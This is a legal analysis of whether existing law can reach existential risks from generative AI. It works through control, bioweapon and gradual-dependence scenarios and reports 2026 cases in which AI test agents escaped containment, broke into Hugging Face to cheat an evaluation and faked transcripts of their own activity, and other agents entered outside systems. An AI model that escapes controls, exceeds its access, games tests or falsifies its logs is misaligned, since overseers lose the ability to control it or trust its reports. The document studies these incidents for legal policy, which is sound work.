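# Whether existing law can address long-run existential risks from generative AI

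## What the question asks and which dangers the law would have to reach

Generative AI models learn patterns from very large data sets and then produce text, code, images or actions. One model can serve many purposes, and these models have reached hundreds of millions of people through products such as ChatGPT. Some AI researchers and some heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, think later systems could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. Legislatures have started to pass statutes in response to this concern, but most existing law is older, and its drafters had in mind collisions, burglaries, bad medicines and epidemics. The question is whether courts and governments can interpret that older law to cover these dangers or need new rules.

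If existing law is enough, prosecutors, judges and agencies can start addressing these risks without waiting for new legislation. But nobody will work on closing its gaps if people wrongly believe that it is enough.

### Models, agents and what "embedded" means

Much earlier regulation of AI was designed for predictive software, such as programs that score loan applicants or flag suspicious transactions. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), generative AI breaks the assumptions behind those rules because its training, outputs and supply chain are different. The supply chain will raise the most difficulties in the rest of this report. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth uses that product, so each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

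An AI agent is a generative model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It can book a flight, for example, whereas a chatbot would only explain how.

*Converging Risks*, from the policy research group the Federation of American Scientists, describes AI as a capability embedded in biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making. The chapters below use "embedded AI" slightly more strictly, to mean generative AI built into infrastructure, software, firms or government so deeply that removing it is slow or costly. Suppose a regional power company buys a model to summarise its maintenance logs. A year later the model runs as an agent that forecasts demand and drafts switching orders for the grid, and an engineer approves each one. The drafts are good, so the engineer stops reading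 them closely. Later the company drops the approval step and does not replace the people who could balance the grid by hand when they retire, so switching the model off would now cause blackouts.

The company is invented, but there is evidence for the habits that the story relies on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. The report lists three features of a deployment that affect how badly a loss of control could go: how critical the surrounding system is (as with energy grids), what the AI system has access to, and what it has permission to do. At the power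 company, the surrounding system was highly critical from the start, and each sensible-looking decision gave the AI system a little more access and permission.

### Extinction, permanent loss and recoverable disaster

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in twenty would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be existential, because there would still be courts, governments, insurers and people to rebuild.

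Writers on AI often conflate "catastrophic" and "existential" risks. In June 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) urged companies, officials and journalists to keep the two terms apart. United States law already does so. Under a 2022 Act, now in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, "existential risk" means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A separate term, "global catastrophic risk", covers events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization on a global scale. These definitions don't mention AI, but the Act's list of example threats includes accidental or intentional ones from emerging technologies. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of such risks. Pielke reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the department has since published its first.

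The American statutory definition of "existential risk" is narrower than the one used here. It would not cover a world in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can never again decide anything important. Many people who worry about AI would still count that as an existential catastrophe.

The distinction between recoverable and existential disasters also matters legally, because probably nobody could sue or pay damages after an existential one. Any useful rule must therefore change what people do beforehand.

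### Three test cases

In the control case, an AI agent acts outside its authorization and nobody can stop it. Bengio and colleagues say this requires three conditions. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In the power company, the agent might copy itself to rented servers and keep issuing switching orders after the company has revoked its access. A court can hold only people and firms to account for what the agent does, such as the developer, the power company or whoever set the task. The first victims would be customers without electricity, and in the worst version everyone would be a victim. The harm might appear within hours, or it might appear late, because models now often distinguish a test from real use and a dangerous capability can go undetected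 until after release. Victims can sue if people regain control, but otherwise there may be no court to hear them. Even with a working court, they may struggle to establish when and how the failure occurred if several agents were interacting.

In the weapon case, a person uses a model to make a mass-casualty weapon, such as a modified virus. That person is plainly a criminal, so the harder question concerns the developer. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is less clear how much models help in practice. Early trials that compared people with and without a model found small effects or none, while a later one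 found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. Some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold beginners back. A pathogen may already have spread by the time people fall ill and the harm becomes visible. The attacker may by then be dead or penniless, which leaves the developer as the defendant worth suing, if investigators can tell which model the attacker used. That is harder with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because people can run them without any monitoring. The developer also cannot recall them.

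In the **dependence case**, firms, ministries and households hand one function after another to embedded AI until people can no longer take them back, without any system escaping or anyone attacking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Voters and consumers steer these institutions deliberately, while workers steer them just by being necessary. In the United States, labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, workers lose that influence, and deliberate influence fades with it. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to attend to its citizens, and companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds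 on shaping policy. Competition pushes out anyone who holds back from using AI. In the end, people can neither command resources nor influence outcomes, and might not be able to secure even their own subsistence.

In this case, thousands of managers and officials take the actions that eventually harm everyone. The damage could go unnoticed for years because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, output might grow quickly and people might even become richer while their influence shrank.

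Suing would be difficult long before any collapse, because the dependence case may involve no unlawful act. The power company that let its last grid engineers retire may have broken no rule, and the same is true of its customers, its lenders, and the regulator that started using a similar model to check the company's filings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. A claimant normally needs an event to complain of and a defendant who had a duty to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish this "passive" loss of control, which comes from over-reliance, from the "active" kind in the control case.

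### How far experts disagree about the danger

Expert opinion ranges from near certainty to dismissal. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. These experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The systems covered by their review lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not include the intrusions by AI agents in 2026.

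In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly warned that no other human activity was as dangerous as AI development, the news site Axios collected estimates of the probability of doom from AI in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

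These figures should carry little weight. The speakers gave them at different times, and some used "doom" to mean extinction while others meant the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Hinton, who is worried about the risk, calls such estimates wild guesses, and LeCun, who is not, says much the same.

The dependence case is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalled while human workers were still necessary, the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be much weaker. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible between now and 2030.

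Lawmakers need not settle how likely these dangers are before acting, because a small probability of a very large harm can justify some precautions. Michael Frank made a comparison with asteroids in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written in mid-2023 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He pointed out that NASA had been spending $150 million a year to find and track large ones. How much precaution is justified, and at whose expense, does depend on the probability, which is still disputed.

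### Existing law, new law and the moving line between them

General law, which was not written for AI, includes tort law (under which victims of a wrong sue for compensation), criminal law, consumer law, emergency powers, human rights law and international law. AI-specific law consists of statutes written for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier developers.

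There is no serious doubt that general law applies to AI in some way. Frank wrote in the CSIS essay that statutes against injury "do not evaporate just because an AI algorithm is involved", and he thought it reasonable to assume that if an algorithm hacked into a computer, its developer or user would be liable. He also wanted Congress to close "obvious gaps" around existential risk. These positions are consistent, because a body of law can cover thousands of ordinary harms from a technology and still miss the one that matters most. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, makes this complaint about existing regulatory initiatives, arguing that they deal with consumer safety, cybersecurity, data protection and privacy but do not address the existential threat.

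A statute is a text that a legislature enacts. Common law is the body of rules that judges in countries such as the United States and England have built up case by case, and it includes much of those countries' tort law. Judges can openly extend a common-law rule when a new situation resembles an old one, but with a statute they have to work from its wording. American lawyers often consult the common law in the *Restatements*, which are scholarly summaries of it. *Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether courts are again stretching such texts beyond a reasonable reading. The *Restatement* of contract law it refers to dates from 1981.

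The other distinction is between ex ante rules, which impose duties before any harm occurs, and ex post rules, which attach consequences afterwards. An ex ante rule could require the power company to test its agent and keep staff who can run the grid by hand, while an ex post rule could let customers claim for food spoiled in a blackout. The prospect of paying those claims might also make the company more careful in advance. General law contains both kinds of rule. Regulators license aircraft and medicines before anyone uses them, but tort and criminal law mostly apply after somebody has done something wrong.

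What counts as "existing" law also changes over time. When Frank wrote in 2023, the AI Act was still a bill, which the European Parliament had just voted on. The EU adopted it in 2024, other AI statutes followed up to 2026, and these laws are now partly in force. Lawyers have already begun to argue over how broadly to read them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the scope of this duty depends on a single definition, which the institute wants regulators to interpret in light of the duty's purpose. A statute written for AI only a couple of years ago therefore raises the same problem of interpretation as a nineteenth-century tort rule.

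## Reading an existing rule to cover a danger its authors did not foresee

Lawyers routinely apply old rules to new facts, usually without dispute. A law against theft, for example, covers a phone that went on sale last week. Extended interpretation is the contested form of this practice, where the new facts only partly resemble the old ones and someone has to argue that the rule still applies. The argument can start from the ordinary meaning of the words, the purpose of the rule, or earlier court decisions.

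Suppose the power company whose engineers stopped reading the agent's drafts holds a 1995 licence that requires "a qualified operator" in the control room at all times. The last engineer retires, and the company leaves the AI agent on duty. The wording favours a regulator who objects, because anyone in 1995 would have taken an operator to be a person, though the drafters were not thinking about machines. The purpose of the requirement is harder to settle. If the drafters wanted competent switching decisions, the agent may do better than the engineer did, but if they wanted somebody who could take over when the equipment failed, it does not qualify. People who agree that purpose matters often disagree in this way about what the purpose was.

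### The core and the edge of a rule

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which grows with new inventions. The word's meaning does not settle those cases, so a judge has to decide them, and a sensible judge does so by considering what the rule is for. Hart also described a judge who instead picks out some features of an ordinary car, such as running on land, carrying a person and propelling itself, and treats them as a definition. That judge might keep an electric toy car out of the park and let an aeroplane in.

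Lon Fuller thought that purpose mattered even in the core of a rule. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some residents want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Anyone would call it a vehicle, yet a ban on vehicles meant to protect quiet or safety gives no reason to keep it out. Fuller probably did not dispute that a rule has a blurred edge, as Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. He used the truck to challenge the idea that language alone fixes the core. Fuller's other example was a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One passenger nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller thought a judge could fine the second man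 and release the first without being disloyal to the law.

On Fuller's view, a court may apply a rule to an AI danger that its words miss, if the rule's purpose plainly covers it. On Hart's view, purpose matters mainly in borderline cases, so a legislature that chose the wrong words may be stuck with them. Fuller's method covers more new dangers, but it makes it harder for people to tell in advance what the law forbids. A judge who dislikes a regulation can also use its purpose to narrow it.

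### Analogy and the growth of common law

Course notes on Hart from Pomona College imagine a rickshaw business that wants to cross a college lawn closed to vehicles. Earlier decisions treated cars as vehicles, but not bicycles or roller skates. A rickshaw carries paying passengers, like a taxi, but has no engine, like a bicycle. Hart cites the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin on this "competition of opposite analogies", in which a new case resembles both cases where courts applied a rule and cases where they declined to. The power company's regulator might have accepted an engineer who watched the control room by video from home, but rejected a timer that made routine switches overnight. The agent exercises judgment, like the engineer, but is a machine, like the timer. Someone still has to decide which resemblance matters, usually by considering the rule's purpose.

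In common law, a series of small extensions can add up to a large change. *Unsettled Law* traces this in American contract law. Courts at first enforced agreements that two sides had voluntarily bargained over. By the middle of the twentieth century, they also enforced standard forms that a customer signed without negotiation. In 1996, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a federal appeals court enforced terms that the buyer of a CD-ROM could not read until he had paid for it and opened the package. Courts then extended the idea to websites, where terms linked in a footer may bind visitors who never click the link.

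Courts could extend tort law to AI in the same way, but slowly, because judges decide only the cases that somebody brings, usually after harm has occurred. Small accidents with AI agents, or failed attempts to build weapons with AI, might give courts cases to learn from before a large disaster. Human dependence on AI may produce no lawsuits for courts to start from.

### The law of the horse

In the year he wrote *ProCD*, Judge Frank Easterbrook also gave the best-known defence of applying old legal principles to new technology. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) told a conference on internet law that its subject barely existed as a separate field. The title came from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". The ordinary rules of contract, licensing and tort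 cover buying horses, racing them and being kicked by them, and somebody who studied only the horse cases would miss the principles behind those rules. Easterbrook also expected many predictions about new technologies to be wrong, which would make any rules based on them wrong too. He wanted lawyers first to get the law on existing technologies right, because it was still unsettled.

Dickinson (2026) makes a similar case about generative AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He sees the same pattern from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT: people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws about it. In his view, these laws protect established firms, discourage experiments and replace old principles with brittle special rules.

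In *The Law of the Horse*, Lawrence Lessig (1999) replied to Easterbrook that the internet did have something to teach about law in general. He argued that social norms, prices and the physical set-up of the world also control behaviour, and that many legal rules depend on them without mentioning them. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children was fairly easy to follow in a shop. The owner of a website in the 1990s could not see who was visiting, so the same ban did not work well online.

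Later events partly supported both Easterbrook and Lessig. Courts kept applying contract and tort law online, but Congress also passed special statutes on children's privacy and digital copyright. *Unsettled Law* quotes a 2021 statement in which Lessig accepts much of Easterbrook's caution. He wrote that courts should normally apply settled rules in obvious ways, with exceptions at least where technology has changed fundamentally and the consequences for important institutions are "severe".

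Crootof and Ard write in *Structuring Techlaw* that lawyers conventionally approach a new technology by looking for something "exceptional" about it. Existential risk is exceptional because nobody can correct the mistake. Easterbrook's advice works well when courts can watch a technology develop and adjust the rules afterwards, which is possible only if people survive the early errors. His doubts about prediction are harder to dismiss, because a legislature acting early against extinction has to guess even more than one regulating websites.

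### How far American courts will stretch a statute

Criminal statutes are the hardest to extend to cases their drafters did not foresee. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had taken a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered motor vehicles, including any self-propelled vehicle "not designed for running on rails". Those words literally cover an aeroplane, and stealing one does the same sort of harm as stealing a car. But the Court threw out the conviction, reasoning that the words would make an ordinary person think of something that moves on land, and that people are entitled to fair warning of what is a crime. Hart recognised that a court might deliberately choose such a narrow reading out of fairness to defendants, though he thought the policy "possibly a bad one".

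Courts have also narrowed criminal statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer "without authorization". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the Act, read literally, covers people who look at social media at work or share a password with a partner. Judges eventually interpreted it more narrowly, after prosecutors had charged people for breaking a website's terms of service or using an employer's network for private purposes. A prosecutor who wants to use the Act against a developer whose agent broke into a computer has to work within that narrower interpretation and prove intent.

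Regulators face a different obstacle, the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA read "system" to include shifting generation across the grid from coal to gas and renewables. The word can be read that way, but the Supreme Court rejected the reading in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) because Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to claim such a power. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress writes broad language so that agencies can respond to big new problems.

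An agency that tried to halt a dangerous training run under a 1970s statute would be in the position she described. A greater danger requires the agency to use a larger power, and a court will be more insistent that the statute grant that power explicitly, which nobody in the 1970s had reason to do. A modest order under the same statute, such as a demand for records, would be easier to defend.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court also ended the practice, dating from its 1984 *Chevron* decision, of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, so a regulator with a novel theory of how a statute covers AI can no longer win just because the theory is reasonable. An agency's expertise may still persuade judges, and Congress can still expressly grant agencies discretion. Nor does the decision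 rule out broad readings, since a judge could reach one independently.

Neither decision restricts how state judges develop tort law.

### The European method and a worked example

The Court of Justice of the European Union gives a law's purpose more weight than many American judges do, who consult it only when they find the text unclear. The Court's settled approach is to consider a provision's wording together with its objectives, its context and EU law as a whole. Part of the reason is that EU legislation exists in 24 equally authoritative languages, so dictionary definitions rarely settle what a provision means. The Court still will not read a provision against its clear wording.

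A recent dispute over the EU's AI Act shows how much can depend on the way a rule is read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data sets. The platform disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI also told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of such models, though it is not clear that it had to.

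Article 55 requires developers of models to report serious incidents, but the Act defines a serious incident only for an AI *system*, meaning a working product, and treats a model as a component of one. The Institute for Law & AI attributes this mismatch to how the Act was drafted. The original bill covered only systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added the part on models after ChatGPT appeared but did not adapt the definition.

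The definition also requires a particular kind of harm. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack by about 700 AI agents on Hugging Face's computers was probably not a "serious incident" as the rule is worded. Nobody died, EU law does not class the platform as critical infrastructure, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The rule also covers harm to property, but "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects.

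The purpose of the reporting rule supports a broader reading. Regulators collect these reports because developers know far more about their models than any official does, and a definition that leaves out many cyberattacks defeats that aim. The Commission's own guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" as serious incidents. Their example is "(self-)exfiltration", which includes a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports this inference because it calls for developers to report serious breaches that their models helped to cause. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The breach also seems serious, since some 1,200 agents got round controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another,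 and some faked the transcripts of their own activity.

Even a court that accepted all this would have to decide whether the Act covered the models. The Act applies to models on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage. The exemption does not extend to testing in the real world, but MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. LawAI relies on the involvement of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July while the incident was under way. If Sol brings the incident within the Act, a proper report must describe the unreleased model too. This argument works only because a released model happened to be involved, and an attack by internal models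 alone might never be reported to the AI Office.

LawAI's reading of "serious incident" has a fair chance before the Court of Justice, especially since the Commission agrees with it. The best objection is that companies can be fined for failing to report, and rules enforced by fines should be clear. Until a court decides, developers choose which reading to follow. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

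The purposive reading would bring much of the control case within the duty. LawAI thinks it could also cover a material increase in biological risk, which would help with the weapon case, though the text gives less support there. It would help little with the dependence case, because no one would call the retirement of the power company's last engineer an incident.

### When the wording stops tracking the danger

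The AI Act's definition fits Hugging Face badly because it uses a short list of harms as a proxy, or stand-in, for the risks that regulators need to hear about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats the word "vehicle" in Hart's park as a proxy too, perhaps for noise, fumes and danger to pedestrians. Proxies are useful because they can make rules easier to follow. Drivers can follow a limit of 55 miles an hour more easily than an order to drive safely, even if some would be safe at 60. But proxies fail when circumstances change or when somebody looks for a way round them.

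The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit. These missiles were not "in orbit" in the accepted sense, so they did not violate the treaty, although they could have struck the United States from space without its early-warning system detecting them.

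Sometimes a statute's text leaves a court little room to adapt it to new technology. In 1992 Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, and it passed the Audio Home Recording Act to collect royalties on digital recording equipment. But the Act's definitions excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from a hard drive, the court followed the text even though it acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". A court that gave more weight to the Act's purpose would have wanted a different result, but it would have had to overcome an express exclusion.

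Proxies can also cover too much. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. American export controls on supercomputers went wrong more gradually. In 1991 they applied to machines that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As commercial computers improved, the government kept raising the threshold, which reached 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could exceed any limit by linking ordinary computers together. Some AI rules now use a similar measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

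Legislators can make later interpretation easier by stating a rule's purpose in the text and telling courts to read every provision in light of that purpose. According to LawAI's article, even judges who normally keep strictly to the wording must then consider purpose. Such a clause helps less in an older statute, because it usually states a purpose that people had in mind when the statute was written.

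### Rules made for software with one job

The AI Act's confusion between systems and models is part of a wider problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper on predictive and generative AI, examines how well regulatory tools designed for single-task software work for general-purpose models.

Testing is the clearest case. To check a program that predicts loan repayment, an auditor can run it on past borrowers whose outcomes are known and count the errors, and a second auditor can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task with known right answers, so auditors measure broad abilities instead and hope the results carry over to real use. But a different prompt or further training can change how the model behaves. For this reason, Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, a California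 bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or help cause critical harm. Wang and colleagues argue that such harm also depends on what users and deploying companies do.

Responsibility is harder to assign as well. A firm that builds lending software for a bank knows how the bank will use it, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, and the law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm. Nobody holds the maker of a telephone liable for crimes that people arrange by phone. Once another company has retrained the model for its own product, it may be impossible to separate the original model from the changes. Regulators also need expertise from more fields, because one model can raise questions of copyright, defamation and biological weapons, each with its own rules and specialists.

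Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to target uses and consequences. The different uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size. These are poor proxies for harm, and rules based on them invite evasion. Wang and colleagues compare such rules to the EU's legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky.

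They make an exception, which covers much of the danger at issue here, for rules aimed at the technology itself. They accept such rules if regulating its uses is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harm. Their example is nuclear safety, where nobody wants to wait for a meltdown before acting. The Hugging Face breach suggests that, in the control case, the exception may matter more than the general advice, because the main model involved was not in any product and a regulator would have had no commercial use to examine.

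Their discussion of biosecurity describes a gap that courts cannot close through interpretation. Controls on laboratories and dangerous materials are designed on the assumption that an attacker needs both, along with years of training. If a model supplies only the knowledge, the controls still help, because the attacker has to get hold of the materials. But if a model finds a way to make a weapon from ingredients that anyone can buy, the controls are no longer an obstacle, and even a very broad reading of a list of restricted materials would not cover those ingredients.

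## Applying criminal law: the 2026 intrusions by AI agents

The Hugging Face breach is the closest case lawyers have had to the control case. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into the platform, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would plainly have applied. But the intruders were AI agents, and nobody has shown that any person wanted them to enter the platform.

### What the agents did and whom they harmed

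OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for its hacking test and relied on a closed environment to contain them. The agents got out and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". The agents had apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

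The agents did little damage. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five data sets that seemed connected with hacking tests. The main victim was Hugging Face, which had to investigate the breach and secure its systems.

Other incidents soon came to light. Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Techdirt points out that some of the prompts had told the models they were in a simulation. In September, Australians learned that in June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence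 that it had seen patient records.

### Access and authorization

The CFAA offence that fits best punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information from it. "Protected" covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and the agents did obtain information. A victim can also sue if it can show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Hugging Face's spending on the investigation would count towards that sum.

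Authorization is not a serious obstacle either, even though courts have narrowed the term. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the two main decisions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the Act by looking up information they are allowed to see, even for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that copying publicly available data is not access without authorization. Neither decision protects an intruder who uses stolen credentials to enter a company's internal systems. *hiQ* might protect OpenAI for its agents' visits to some American government websites, if the agents saw only public information there, as the company says.

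It is less obvious who accessed the computers. The Ninth Circuit considered this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have made ordinary shoppers criminals.

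OpenAI could not easily use this defence, because no outside customer was directing its agents and they started from the company's own infrastructure. If an AI agent is a tool, the person who accessed Hugging Face is most naturally the company that was running the agent. The judges expressly left such cases open.

### Finding a person with the required intent

The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and the Ninth Circuit held that an AI assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person. The judges borrowed their definition from the federal firearms statutes, and it includes corporations (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). OpenAI could therefore be a defendant, but its agents could not.

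A company has no mind, so American courts attribute to it what its employees do and intend in the course of their work. OpenAI's employees intended to run a test. If anyone intended to enter Hugging Face, it was the agents, and courts have no established way of attributing an AI agent's intention to anyone. At the hearing in the Perplexity case, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" According to the Reuters report on Stockopedia, he also said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

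Some related doctrines look promising but run into the same difficulty. Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit a criminal act as if he had committed it himself. This would probably cover a thief who orders an AI agent to break into a bank, but liability depends on what the human intended. Liability for assisting a crime or joining a conspiracy also requires deliberate participation, according to Just Security. So in the weapon case, a developer that was merely careless about its safeguards would probably not be an accomplice to its user's crime.

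In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026, republished by Mondaq) are more optimistic about a case against a developer. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a federal court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had damaged a car's system. Neither Morris nor Porsche intended the damage, but Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update. OpenAI's situation differs because the company apparently did not intend the entry.

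The same lawyers suggest that the CFAA's recklessness provision could cover a company that sets a highly capable model to attack software, turns off its safeguards and leaves it a restricted connection to the outside. The wording makes this difficult because the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage".

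The Act's history does not support a broader reading either. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state required for unauthorized access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish mistaken or careless entry. Even a judge who followed Fuller and put the statute's purpose first would have trouble reading it more broadly.

As a rough comparison, someone at a shooting range who fires at his own target and kills a passer-by is not a murderer, but he may be guilty of manslaughter if he knew that the wall behind the target was full of holes. The CFAA has no equivalent offence for unauthorized access. Britain has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires an intention to secure access.

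In June 2026, President Trump had directed the Attorney General by executive order to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Such an order can change which cases prosecutors pursue but not what they have to prove.

### Recklessness and the next incident

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a prosecution would succeed. In *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible*, an AFP news agency report published by eNCA, he said that the company or individual "would have to be at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than what criminal lawyers usually mean by recklessness, which is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A person can do that while thinking that the harm probably won't happen.

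On the more usual definition, a prosecutor with a suitable statute would have some evidence. The blogger seldo notes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they* that researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere had published a paper on the same hacking test in May 2026. The paper reported that models looked for weaknesses other than the ones assigned to them. GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times, but 90 of those did not count because it had used a different weakness. That is some warning, though attacking the wrong part of a test is very different from leaving the test and attacking a third party. OpenAI could also argue that the risk was justified because somebody has to find out what a dangerous model can do before the public gets it. That argument would support running the test, but not necessarily relying on that environment to contain the model.

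Calo also said that proving a developer could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen." This seems right, but the CFAA as written requires intent. A company that admits its agents might escape again still does not want them to, so a second escape may be no more criminal under the CFAA than the first. The growing record of incidents will help mainly in civil claims, and in prosecutions under any future statute that requires only recklessness.

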